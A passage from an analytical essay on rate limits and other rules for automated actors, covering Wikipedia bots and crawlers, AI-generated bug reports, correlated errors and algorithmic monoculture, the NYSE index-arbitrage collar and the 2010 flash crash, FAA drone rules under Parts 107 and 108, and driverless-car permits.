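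To reach these figures, they sorted the reverts mainly by the summaries that bots attach to their edits. A faulty bot can attach a false summary, so they also checked random samples of the edits themselves. In July 2016, for instance, Cyberbot II was supposed to add archived copies to dead references, and it described its edits that way in its summaries. Because of a bug, it was deleting part of each reference, which another bot, AnomieBOT, then restored. The two bots reverted each other 41 times in four days on an article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic.

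That is about ten reverts a day, so no plausible rate cap would have stopped them. Editors noticed, and Cyberbot II's developer quickly disabled the bot and fixed it. From April 2010 to October 2012, two other bots made conflicting changes to link formatting before anyone noticed. People had to notice each conflict before it could end, which supports the policy's rule that bots should run at a speed people can review.

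Approved bots sometimes create work for people. In *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, Newcomb and Mangane examined four bots over three weeks in January 2019. Human editors reverted 429 edits by one of them, RonBot. In a random sample of 20 of these edits, 18 appeared to come from a malfunction that put American footballers in the wrong maintenance category.

This study and Geiger and Halfaker's are good evidence that conflict between Wikipedia's bots was rare. Neither compares Wikipedia with a similar site that lets bots run without approval, so they can't show how much of this was due to the approval process. The spread of Wikidata also removed one of the main reasons for bots to revert each other.

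ClueBot NG, a bot that reverts vandalism on Wikipedia, went offline four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) found that the time it took to revert edits almost doubled during these outages, though people and other programs eventually reverted the bad edits that ClueBot NG would have caught. A tight limit on such a bot would save some server capacity, but volunteers would have more work and readers would see vandalism for longer. This is a good reason to let urgent tasks run faster, as Wikipedia does.

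### Crawlers and robots.txt

Crawlers are programs that fetch web pages one after another, for search engines, AI training or other uses. They don't edit anything, but they can cost a website more per page than people do. Wikimedia keeps copies of recently requested pages in data centres near its readers. People tend to read the same popular pages, so a nearby copy is usually available. Crawlers also request obscure pages, which a central data centre has to supply at greater cost.

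Mueller and colleagues found that bots accounted for about 35 percent of page views but at least 65 percent of the most resource-intensive traffic. If the two figures are comparable, an average page view by a bot generated about three and a half times as much of this traffic as one by a person. A limit that counts every request equally does not account for this difference. Crossref, which maintains records of scholarly publications, began to set limits by type of request in July 2026. It expects the change to affect only a few users who send large volumes of complex requests from multiple addresses (*Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability*, 2026).

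Wikipedia's bot policy forbids bots to download large parts of the encyclopedia page by page, and tells operators to use its database dumps, which are bulk files of the content. The editor HaeB objected, in a reply to Mueller and colleagues, that Wikimedia had published no such dump of its images and videos for over a decade. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation asked crawlers to download images and videos at no more than 25 megabits a second. At that speed, copying all 144 million files would take about a year and a half even if they averaged only one megabyte each. Mueller answered that crawlers also scraped content that was available in dumps, probably because their operators preferred a tool that works on any site. Both points seem right. Operators can obey a limit more easily when they have a reasonable alternative, but some will ignore the alternative.

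Most websites list the pages that crawlers should leave alone in a text file called robots.txt. The rules can cover all crawlers or name particular ones. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 64 percent of the files in its sample contained only rules for all crawlers. Sites can also set different rules for crawlers that gather training data than for those that build search indexes or fetch a page at a user's request.

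*terms.txt* (2026) reports that restrictions on AI crawlers were almost absent from a group of large text collections in April 2023, and that a year later they covered more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. But robots.txt can't block crawlers, which obey it only if their operators choose to.

How many crawlers obey robots.txt is disputed. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) tested rules ranging from a request to slow down to a ban on the whole site. Under a full ban, an obedient crawler would fetch only robots.txt, so the study measured the share of each crawler's requests that went to that file. Compliance fell as the rules became stricter. Crawlers that help websites improve their search rankings complied most, followed closely by AI assistants and AI search crawlers, although individual bots varied a lot. *Is Misinformation More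 Open?* (2025) cites one earlier study that found moderate compliance among AI bots and another that found major AI crawlers generally obeyed.

Wikimedia's experience was worse. Petrillo and Müller report that some crawlers ignored robots.txt, got around rate limits and faked their identities. These findings may be less contradictory than they look, because a study that identifies crawlers by name will miss those posing as ordinary browsers. It may also attribute an impostor's requests to the well-known company whose crawler was imitated.

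A ban by name also restricts only the crawlers that give their real names, which gives other crawlers a reason to hide theirs. Wikimedia's API limits instead encourage bots to identify themselves by giving those that do more capacity, but this incentive is weak for a scraper that can already use thousands of IP addresses.

### Queues of work for people to check

A volunteer project can't add people who understand its code as easily as a website operator can add servers. Open-source projects publish their code and accept bug reports and proposed changes from anyone. Writing these used to take enough effort to limit how many people sent, but AI has removed much of that effort.

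Bug reports for QEMU, a program that lets one computer imitate another, rose sharply from about March 2026. Bennée (2026), in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, describes one account that filed 120 seemingly valid reports within a few minutes. At 15 minutes each, reading them would take 30 hours. One AI-written report was nearly 4,000 words long and included its own test program. After a long read, Bennée found that it described a way to make QEMU stop by feeding it corrupted data, but still couldn't tell whether this was serious without asking a specialist.

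Many AI-written submissions are bad. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined proposed code changes that maintainers, the people who run a project, had flagged as low-quality AI output. The number of these changes rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Maintainers rarely accepted them and typically closed them within three days. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey which found that the largest projects were the most affected and that their maintainers ranked burnout as their top concern.

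A rule aimed only at AI submissions would be hard to enforce. Contributors disclosed their use of AI in only 14 percent of the cases Vanderose studied, and some maintainers' only stated reason for rejecting a change was that it looked like AI. The study's count of AI submissions therefore probably includes some human work and misses AI work good enough to go unnoticed.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, tried several ways to reduce low-quality AI-generated security reports. LWN, a news site about free software, reports that they began asking people who reported flaws to declare any use of AI. Three or four did, and then people stopped admitting it. Banning offenders didn't work well either, because they could open new accounts the next day. In January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reported flaws because it was receiving too much slop.

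The reports then got better, but the workload remained. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote in *The pressure* (May 2026) that security reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day, and that their quality was far higher than ever before. In a *Daniel's week* email (2026), he wrote that by 5 June the project had thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities to announce with its next release, more than in any previous release. A quality filter would have let these reports through. A cap on submissions would have given the maintainers some relief but delayed reports of real flaws that attackers could find with the same tools.

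## Errors that many machines make at once

If a thousand programs make the same mistake on the same day, they can do serious damage even if each one stays within its rate limit. A correlated error is a mistake that many actors make together because they share a model, data or a strategy. People make correlated errors too, but unlike people, programs at different firms can be exact copies of each other.

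Suppose a group makes N decisions. The loss from each one varies with a standard deviation of σ, which measures how far it typically falls from the average. The correlation between any two losses is ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. Then

**variance of the total loss = Nσ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)**

Each decision contributes σ² to the variance of the total, and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of decisions contributes ρσ². The standard deviation of the total is the square root of this variance. For 1,000 independent decisions, it is about 32σ. If ρ is only 0.1, it is about 318σ, because each of the 999,000 ordered pairs adds 0.1σ² to the variance. At that correlation, the good and bad results of 1,000 decisions cancel out only about as well as those of ten independent decisions.

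Machines that err less often than people can be more dangerous in large numbers if they all err at the same time. If 1,000 people each make one decision a day, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of getting it wrong, they make about 20 mistakes a day and almost never more than 40. If 1,000 copies of a program make the decisions instead, and all of them are wrong on the same 1 percent of days, the average falls to ten mistakes a day, but they come as 1,000 mistakes on one day in a hundred.

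If 1,000 mistakes in a day do a hundred times as much harm as ten, correlation between mistakes doesn't change the average loss. The program is then better than the people, and its bad days are no reason to limit it. The argument for a limit depends on harm growing faster than the number of mistakes. This can happen when a repair team can fix only 40 mistakes a day, or when so many traders sell at once that nobody is left to buy.

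### The New York Stock Exchange's collar on index arbitrage

The New York Stock Exchange spent 17 years restricting index arbitrage, a strategy that raised this worry. It exploits a gap between two prices for nearly the same thing. A futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, fixes a price today for the value of the index on a later date, so it should trade close to the price of the shares. If the futures become too cheap, arbitrageurs buy them and sell the shares. They can all see the same gap, so they tend to sell together. Each sale makes sense, so this is a correlated action more than an error, but critics blamed it for making share prices more volatile.

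The exchange introduced Rule 80A in 1988 as one of its responses to the crash of October 1987. In July 1990, after more turbulence in 1989, it amended the rule to put a "collar" on index arbitrage. Whenever the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 50 points from the previous day's close, arbitrageurs could sell S&P 500 shares only at a price above the last different price. This let them sell as prices rose without pushing a falling market lower. After a 50-point rise, they could buy only at a price below the last different price. The restriction ended at the end of the day, or earlier if the Dow returned to within 25 points of the previous close.

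Overdahl and McMillan (1997) point out in *Another Day, Another Collar* that the collar covered index arbitrage orders however they reached the trading floor. Traders usually relied on computers to buy or sell hundreds of shares at once, but anyone who did index arbitrage by hand faced the same restriction. The collar didn't restrict programs that followed other strategies.

As share prices rose, the 50-point threshold triggered the collar more often. According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2007), the collar came on nine times in 1993 and 366 times in 1998, or more than once per trading day on average. By 1998, 50 points was little more than half a percent of the Dow. In February 1999 the exchange switched to a threshold of 2 percent, which would have triggered the collar only 42 times in 1998, according to the SEC's *Order Approving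 Proposed Rule Change by the New York Stock Exchange* (1999). The exchange repealed the rule in October 2007.

### Whether the collar worked

Overdahl and McMillan studied 39 occasions between August 1990 and December 1993 when the collar came on in the middle of the day. They compared these with 27 control days between October 1986 and July 1990, when the Dow also moved 50 points but no collar existed. For each day they looked at up to 90 minutes before and after the Dow crossed the threshold. The table gives their averages for days when the market fell, except the second row, which also includes days when it rose.

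| Measure | Days with the collar, before and after | Control days, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted arbitrage sales | $124 million, then $45 million | $100 million, then $130 million |
| Share of a price gap that the stock index closed each minute | 13.1%, then 7.3% | 10.9%, then 10.4% |
| Bid-ask spread | 0.96%, then 1.00% | 0.82%, then 0.88% |
| Minute-by-minute volatility of the stock index, in basis points | 3.55, then 2.34 | 3.05, then 3.90 |

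The collar restrained the trades it was aimed at. On both falling and rising days, arbitrage dropped to 28 percent of the level predicted from the control days. Brokers' customers almost stopped making these trades, and their sales on falling days went from $25 million to $2 million.

The two markets stayed linked anyway, though more loosely. Before the collar came on, half of a gap between futures and share prices would have closed in about five minutes if nothing else had moved prices. Afterwards, it would have taken about nine minutes. Overdahl and McMillan suggest that the link survived because arbitrageurs were only one of the routes by which a fall in futures reached share prices. A dealer who sees futures fall can lower the price of a share without waiting for an arbitrageur to sell it. Investors who want to buy or sell the whole market can also compare prices in the two markets and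 choose the better one.

The drop in volatility is the best evidence for the collar. Compared with the control days, minute-by-minute volatility in share prices fell by about half in falling markets and by nearly a fifth in rising ones. But part of this drop was probably due to slower adjustment, because a price that falls by the same amount over more minutes has lower minute-by-minute volatility. The volatility of the futures didn't change significantly, and trading in the shares fell by nearly 30 percent on falling days relative to the controls. Spreads barely moved, so the collar didn't make trading much cheaper, which would have been a clearer benefit.

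The study has a more basic limitation as a test of whether the collar prevented harm. On the control days, which had no collar, share prices moved slightly further after crossing the threshold and then levelled off, so there was usually no spiral for a collar to stop. Overdahl and McMillan also left out days when the futures exchange's own emergency limits took effect, which were probably among the worst, and they didn't test whether the rule had prevented crashes. They concluded that they couldn't attribute the changes they found to the rule, because similar changes had followed large price movements before it existed.

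Later studies disagree about the collar's effect on volatility. Aradhyula and Ergun (2002), in *Trading Collar, Intraday Periodicity, and Stock Market Volatility*, used five-minute data from February 1999 to August 2001, when the collar came on 99 times and stayed on for about two and a half hours on average. They found that volatility in falling markets was 3.4 percent higher while the collar was on. This doesn't show that the collar raised volatility, because it came on only when prices had already moved a long way. Goldstein (2015), in *Circuit Breakers, Trading Collars, and Volatility Transmission Across Markets*, found that volatility fell by a small but statistically significant amount. The fall was larger in rising markets, the opposite of what Overdahl and McMillan had found.

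Ergun (2009), in *NYSE Rule 80A restrictions on index arbitrage and market linkage*, concluded that the collar did not effectively separate the two markets. He also found that volatility passed between them in both directions, which doesn't fit the idea that futures systematically unsettled share prices. When the exchange repealed the rule, it told the SEC that collars neither restrained volatility nor added to it, and that index arbitrage was by then one of many strategies that might affect prices. The SEC had written in 1999 that it "may make little sense to single out index arbitrage" from other program trading (trades in whole baskets of shares).

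Until 1999 Rule 80A also contained a "sidecar", which came closer to targeting machines. If S&P 500 futures fell 12 points, the exchange delayed program trading orders sent through its electronic system by five minutes. SEC staff found that the sidecar had no discernible effect on the market's fall on 27 October 1997. The exchange abolished it because traders sent few program orders while it was in effect.

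This evidence suggests that the collar stopped a lot of arbitrage and achieved little else. It might have helped in a rare crash, but none of these studies can settle that.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell about 9 percent and recovered most of the loss within the hour. The main account comes from a joint investigation by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes that account at length and adds an analysis of every trade in the E-mini, a popular futures contract on the S&P 500.

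At 2:32 p.m. a group of mutual funds began using a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its target was 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. At first high-frequency traders, other intermediaries and arbitrageurs bought the contracts, but soon the high-frequency traders were mostly selling to each other. The investigators called this "hot potato" trading. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that at the height of the crash these traders exchanged about 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. Volume rose although hardly anyone new was buying, and the higher volume caused the funds' program to sell more.

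By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the E-mini, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and an auction set the price at which trading restarted. E-mini prices steadied and then recovered. Many individual shares and funds kept falling for a while, and more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those of a few minutes earlier.

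Kirilenko and colleagues examined whether automated traders changed their behavior during the crash. They classed 16 accounts as high-frequency traders because these accounts traded most often and never held much for long. In the three days before the crash, such accounts made about 34 percent of all trades by volume. As prices fell on 6 May, their buying and selling was related to price movements in much the same way as on those earlier days, while the pattern for slower intermediaries changed more.

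The fast traders don't appear to have malfunctioned, and they didn't start the crash. The problem was that they all kept small holdings. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, while the funds wanted to sell 75,000. Just before the pause, the traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices fell further. A small position protects each firm well on an ordinary day, when another buyer soon turns up, but on 6 May many firms reached their limits at about the same time.

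Precautions inside firms had a similar effect. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee's *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011) describes how extreme prices and delayed data made many high-frequency programs shut down until senior staff had reviewed and restarted them. Each shutdown was sensible for the firm, since a program that trades on bad data can lose a lot of money. But when many firms use similar triggers, they all stop buying at once, so a stop function that would have saved Knight Capital can make a market-wide fall worse.

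### Why regulators chose to halt everyone

Banning automated trading during a fall would have removed most of the remaining buyers on 6 May, while a duty to keep buying would have required firms to accept losses that might ruin them. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee urged the SEC to look into incentives or rules that would keep fast traders quoting, but was wary of relying on them. Even on the old trading floors, dealers' obligations had little effect in extreme conditions because the risks were too great.

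A halt for everyone avoids both problems. Nobody has to decide who is a machine, which strategy a program follows or whose order started the fall. While trading is stopped, people can check whether there has been real news, firms can restart their programs, and buyers can return before the next sale.

The SEC had approved market-wide halts on a trial basis in 1988, but the flash crash didn't trigger them because they required a 10 percent fall. The SEC lowered the thresholds in 2012. As its *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* explains, a one-day fall of 7 or 13 percent in the S&P 500 stops all trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes at or after 3:25 p.m., and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. A separate mechanism keeps trades in each stock within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price doesn't return to the band within 15 seconds,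 trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

Trading halts don't always stop a fall. On 27 October 1997, when one first took effect, the market reopened after 30 minutes and kept falling until it triggered another. Falls of 7 percent halted trading on four days in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. In its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022), the SEC found that these halts had worked as designed and didn't appear to have harmed the market. It called the evidence that they had calmed volatility "not conclusive", although the New York Stock Exchange had argued that they had.

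Researchers have found some benefit from the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that volatility and spreads rose right after trading restarted in March 2020, but that trading volume also rose and buyers returned, especially to the shares that had fallen furthest. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, found that selling pressure eased after the halts. It also looked for a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before a halt locks them in, but found that traders tended to hold back instead. Four halts in ten days of a pandemic are a small sample, and nobody can observe the same days without them. The case for halts is still stronger than the case for the collar, because a halt addresses the shortage of buyers directly, whatever caused it.

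### When many users rely on one model

Economists and computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms. It can do harm without any crash. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 10 percent of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, a good applicant who applies to all five has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being rejected by all of them. If all five use one program with the same error rate, the chance is 1 in 10. Even if the program makes half as many mistakes, it rejects 1 good applicant in 20 at all five, and applying to more employers that use it doesn't help.

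AI agents make this more likely, because agents with different owners may run on the same underlying model, such as Claude or GPT, and so have much the same habits and blind spots. A thousand shopping agents may look like independent customers but all misread a misleading product page in the same way. Trading agents that read the same headline could sell the same share within seconds, as index arbitrageurs did when they saw the same gap.

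Using different models may reduce shared errors less than expected, because developers often train their models on much of the same text, and sometimes on the output of each other's models. This matters most when one model checks another. If each misses 5 percent of faults independently, 0.25 percent get past both. If the checker instead misses half of the faults the first model misses, 2.5 percent get past both, ten times as many.

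Two models that each answer 90 percent of questions correctly will agree on at least 80 percent of them, even if they never make the same mistake. A better measure of similarity than overall agreement is how often the models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This rate also depends on the task, so a figure from exam questions may be a poor guide to how often agents make the same errors when trading or editing.

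### Limiting each actor or the whole group

A limit on each actor can reduce the damage from correlated errors without making the actors any less alike. In the example of 1,000 decisions with a correlation of 0.1, halving the size of every decision halves the standard deviation of the total loss, from 318σ to 159σ, but it also halves the useful work. Reducing the correlation to about 0.024 would also halve the standard deviation, without reducing the useful work.

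Rules that apply to each actor separately can even make their actions more correlated. If a regulator requires every trading program to stop after a 5 percent fall, they will all stop at once. Staggered thresholds would spread the shutdowns out, though each firm would want its own program to stop first.

A limit that targets similar machines needs a way to identify them. The exchange found this hard even with a single strategy. In 1999 brokers complained that its revised definition of index arbitrage might cover other kinds of trade, and the SEC agreed that the exchange should apply the definition carefully. For AI agents, a regulator would have to know which model each one runs on, and probably also its instructions and data sources. It could then cap the combined activity of all agents that share a model, much as an operator might cap the activity of its own fleet.

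A halt can work without this information, but it requires a central place to stop activity and a quick signal that something is wrong. Stock markets have both, while employers who use the same screening program have neither. Each rejected applicant sees only their own rejections, so a shared error could continue for years before anyone noticed.

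## Abilities the rules assume in drones and driverless cars

Two small planes on crossing paths usually miss each other because at least one pilot is looking out of the window. In US air law, eCFR's *§ 91.113 Right-of-way rules* require everyone who operates an aircraft to stay alert enough to "see and avoid" others whenever the weather allows. This assumes a view from the cockpit, which a drone doesn't have. Limits are usually tighter for an actor that lacks an ability everyone else is assumed to have. This reason is separate from speed, shared capacity or correlated errors, because it can justify limiting even a single slow machine that works perfectly.

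Air law treats human pilots similarly. They can't see other traffic inside a cloud either, so they need extra training and instruments to fly there, and a clearance from air traffic control if the airspace is controlled.

### Uncrewed is not the same as automated

An airliner on autopilot is highly automated but has two pilots on board. A hobbyist's drone may have nobody on board and hardly any automation, with a person on the ground steering it by joystick. DroneXL (2025), a drone news site, quotes the FAA as writing that small drones under its current rules, Part 107, rely heavily on hand flying.

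Most of Part 107's limits exist because the pilot is on the ground and lacks the view from the aircraft. A remote pilot still exercises human judgment, but replacing the pilot with software removes that too, and better cameras won't restore it.

### What each small-drone limit stands in for

Nearly half a million people have obtained a Part 107 pilot certificate, according to *The Great Drone Debate* (Daleo, 2026). The table lists the main limits they fly under. The FAA has stated the purpose of the first two limits, and the other entries in the right-hand column are inferences.

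| Limit | Ability it stands in for |
| --- | --- |
| The pilot must be able to see the drone throughout the flight, using nothing stronger than glasses or contact lenses. | Knowing where the aircraft is, which way it is heading and what else is nearby |
| Visibility must be at least three miles, and the drone must stay 500 feet below clouds and 2,000 feet to the side of them. | Spotting another aircraft early enough to avoid it |
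| The drone may not fly higher than 400 feet above the ground, except close to a structure. | Avoiding crewed aircraft, most of which fly higher |
| The drone may not exceed 100 miles an hour. | Reacting in time |
| One person may fly only one drone at a time. | Watching several aircraft at once |

The drone must also give way to everything else in the air. Among crewed aircraft, priority goes roughly to whichever can maneuver least, so a balloon comes before a glider, and a glider before anything with an engine. Since many drones can stop and hover, putting them last makes sense. Under Part 107, a small drone must give way even to an aircraft overtaking it, according to ASSURE's *Right-of-way Rules*. Between crewed aircraft, the one overtaking has to turn aside.

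Giving way requires noticing the other aircraft and then getting out of its way. A small drone is good at getting out of the way, but it depends on a person watching from the ground to notice the other aircraft. If the FAA dropped the line-of-sight rule without replacing it, drones would still be required to give way but would often be unable to.

The lack of an onboard view can't be the whole reason drones come last in right-of-way. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 103.13 Operation near aircraft; right-of-way rules* also requires ultralights to yield to all aircraft, even though these very light aircraft carry a person who can see. The FAA doesn't license ultralight pilots or certify their aircraft, so low priority is probably one of the conditions of light regulation, as it seems to be for drones.

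The line-of-sight rule makes long drone flights difficult. After Hurricane Helene cut off towns in North Carolina in 2024, responders used drones to find survivors and passable roads. *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the rule hampered many of the most valuable flights, such as those along miles of flooded highway. Operators can ask the FAA for a waiver. The largest, according to DroneXL (2026), belongs to the Choctaw Nation of Oklahoma and covers 377 square miles. If a person can follow a small drone for half a mile in every direction, one observer covers about 0.8 square miles, and watching the whole waiver area would take at least 480 observers. A single flight needs observers only along its route, but even a ten-mile delivery would need about ten.

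### Part 108 and the end of the joystick

In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules, called Part 108, to make it routine for drones to fly beyond their pilots' sight. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds, including their load, could deliver packages, spray crops or survey land at or below 400 feet. Operators would need approval for each area they fly in. They would also need a permit, or a certificate if their drones or fleets were large enough to pose more risk.

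Nobody would need a pilot's certificate. A company would appoint an operations supervisor responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators to oversee flights and intervene if necessary. DroneXL reads the proposal as allowing a drone to fly with nobody monitoring it if the manufacturer's instructions didn't call for a coordinator and the FAA accepted those instructions.

The proposal would also rule out designs in which the coordinator steers with a stick, pedals, a throttle or a hand controller, according to an FAA passage quoted by DroneXL. The coordinator could use buttons and touchscreens only for simple commands, such as changing speed, altitude or heading. Rules that treat humans and machines differently usually restrict the machine, but this one restricts the human.

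The FAA explains that drone companies have come to rely on technology more than on human intervention, partly because nobody on board can take over. This is reasonable for a delivery company, because an employee who has spent the morning watching eight drones on a map probably won't do well if one of them, several miles away, suddenly needs to be flown by hand.

Part 108's ban on joysticks is harder to justify for operators who already fly drones out of sight by hand. DJI, a Chinese drone manufacturer, objects that the requirement would exclude most existing fleets, including systems that switch between automated and manual flight. Pilot Institute, a training company, pointed out that it would prevent manual control when satellite navigation fails, according to another DroneXL article (2025). Part 108 would also end the waivers under which these operators now work, and Pilot Institute says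 they have flown safely for years. The best way to check whether the ban makes anyone safer would be to compare accident rates for hand-flown and automated flights under those waivers.

### Who gives way when neither can see

Once a drone is out of sight, it can't depend on a person on the ground to notice other aircraft. Many crewed aircraft carry ADS-B Out, a transmitter that broadcasts their position, and a drone can pick up the signal. To detect an aircraft that isn't broadcasting, the drone needs other sensors, which can be expensive and heavy and use a lot of power.

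The FAA's answer was to move the duty to the other aircraft. In a January 2026 notice, the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), it describes Part 108 drones as having "presumptive right-of-way over manned aircraft". The drone would have to yield only if the crewed aircraft:

- is broadcasting its position by ADS-B Out or an approved alternative device
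- is in Class B or Class C airspace, the controlled airspace around busier airports
- is taking off from or landing at an airport or heliport
- is over a Category 5 area, the most densely populated of five categories.

Drones would need to be able to detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting only in Class B and C airspace and over Category 5 areas. A drone would mostly have priority in places where it isn't required to detect these aircraft. This makes some sense, because a duty to yield is useless if the drone can't tell that another aircraft is there. A balloon has priority for a similar reason, because it can't do much to avoid a collision.

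The crewed aircraft's pilot may not be able to see the drone either. In comments to the FAA, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA, 2025) cites a 2017 Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University study that modeled pilots flying near airports at 60 to 160 knots. Their chance of spotting a small drone was far below 50 percent in every case, and well under 10 percent for hobby-sized drones. At 100 knots an aircraft covers about 170 feet a second, so a pilot who first notices a hovering drone 1,000 feet ahead has less than six seconds to avoid it.

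The study is a poor guide to the largest drones that Part 108 would allow, which could weigh as much as a small plane. The proposal would require anti-collision lights, which NAAA, the association of crop-dusting pilots, says it has sought for 12 years. The lights would not make a small delivery drone much easier to see against trees or buildings.

Crewed aircraft would also have no electronic means of detecting drones. Part 108 would forbid drones to transmit ADS-B Out, and crewed aircraft can't receive Remote ID, the signal that drones do broadcast. Drones may still detect the planes, so pilots' groups call this a "one-way visibility gap", according to DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), a law firm's summary of the comments. When a plane isn't broadcasting, its pilot would have to give way to the drone, but the drone may not detect the plane either.

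### The cost of being visible

Many drone companies would prefer every crewed aircraft to broadcast its position. Some commenters told the FAA that this was the only workable way to prevent collisions at low altitude. The FAA considered requiring ADS-B Out on all crewed aircraft below 500 feet, but decided against proposing it because of the cost and burden. Under Part 108, aircraft owners could avoid that cost if they accepted lower priority than a drone.

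AOPA replies that some owners wouldn't have this choice. At least 17,000 crewed aircraft in the United States have no electrical system and can't carry ADS-B Out. Even when an aircraft has ADS-B Out, terrain and obstacles can block the signal at low altitude. Portable, low-power transmitters could help, and AOPA wants the FAA to approve and subsidize them. But in January 2026 the FAA was still asking the public whether any suitable ones existed.

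AOPA also pointed out that the proposal doesn't explicitly require drones to carry a receiver, even though the portable devices signal directly to nearby aircraft and not to ground stations. A drone that gets its traffic information from the ground could miss an aircraft carrying one of the devices.

Whether it is cheaper to equip planes or drones depends on the price of each device and the number of aircraft that need it. The FAA's notice gives neither price. Even if transmitters for planes were much cheaper than sensors for drones, the planes' owners shouldn't necessarily have to pay for them. The drone companies are the ones who gain from the new flights, so they could pay for the transmitters. This would address AOPA's complaint about cost, but not its complaint that transmitters fail.

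For that reason AOPA wants drones to detect every aircraft in all airspace, whether or not it is broadcasting. Some manufacturers say that even the FAA's more limited requirement is unrealistic. CSIS takes a middle position and recommends independent detection wherever drones are likely to meet aircraft that don't broadcast, with wider use of transmitters as a second layer.

CSIS's criticism of the population categories is convincing. The number of people on the ground affects how much harm a falling drone does, but is a poor guide to how likely the drone is to hit a plane. Crop dusters fly very low over land where hardly anyone lives, and the proposal wouldn't require drones there to detect a plane that wasn't broadcasting. AOPA adds that a pilot can't tell from the air where one population category ends and the next begins, so priority could change mid-flight without the pilot knowing.

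The proposal goes further in "shielded areas", which include the space within 50 feet of power lines, railroad tracks, bridges and pipelines. AOPA reads it as giving drones there priority even over aircraft that are broadcasting their position. The FAA assumes that crewed aircraft rarely fly in these areas, but aviation groups say they often do, for example to inspect power lines.

AOPA also thinks it is wrong to give a drone with nobody on board priority over an aircraft carrying people. It would allow a few exceptions, such as a drone hovering beside a structure to inspect it, and would apply the ordinary rules to future uncrewed aircraft that carry passengers. Better sensors on drones wouldn't answer this objection, because it is about who could die in a collision.

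On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, within minutes of each other. According to AOPA, Amazon said that neither the drones nor their supporting technology was at fault, and resumed deliveries two days later with extra checks for moving obstacles. The crash suggests that both drones had the same blind spot, which would be a small example of correlated error. It doesn't measure how well drones avoid aircraft, because they hit a crane.

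### The comments and the final rule

The FAA counted roughly 3,100 comments on the proposal, more than half of which discussed right of way. The Federal Register's record of the proposal, FAA (2025), lists 1,025,014 comments. DroneXL describes the 3,100 as "substantive", so most of the rest may have been copies of form letters. In the FAA's summary, many commenters favored wider use of transmitters, many had practical objections to making crewed aircraft yield, and a smaller group opposed making crewed aircraft carry more equipment.

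The FAA reopened comments on these questions for 14 days in January 2026. Harrison (2026) reported in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that on 10 July the agency sent a final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations. The rule's contents weren't public at that point. Ryan reported that it was still under review on 3 December, four days before Congress's deadline. The FAA may have changed the right-of-way provisions since it proposed them.

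### Permits and crash reports for driverless cars

A driverless car has the same speed limits as other cars and gives way at the same junctions. Its extra limits mostly apply before and after the drive. A person gets a licence after a short test, and the state assumes the new driver has many other abilities, such as understanding a police officer's wave. It can't assume this of software, so California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, for testing without one and for public use. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, a duty that ordinary motorists don't have.

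A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 showed why such assumptions matter. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. Traffic law doesn't need a rule against driving off with someone under the car, because it assumes that human drivers will realize someone is there.

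California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. Cruise's first reports to the federal regulator left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The permit gave the state a quick way to take the cars off the road. The reporting duty worked less well because it relied on the company to describe its own failure.

### How driverless cars compare with human drivers

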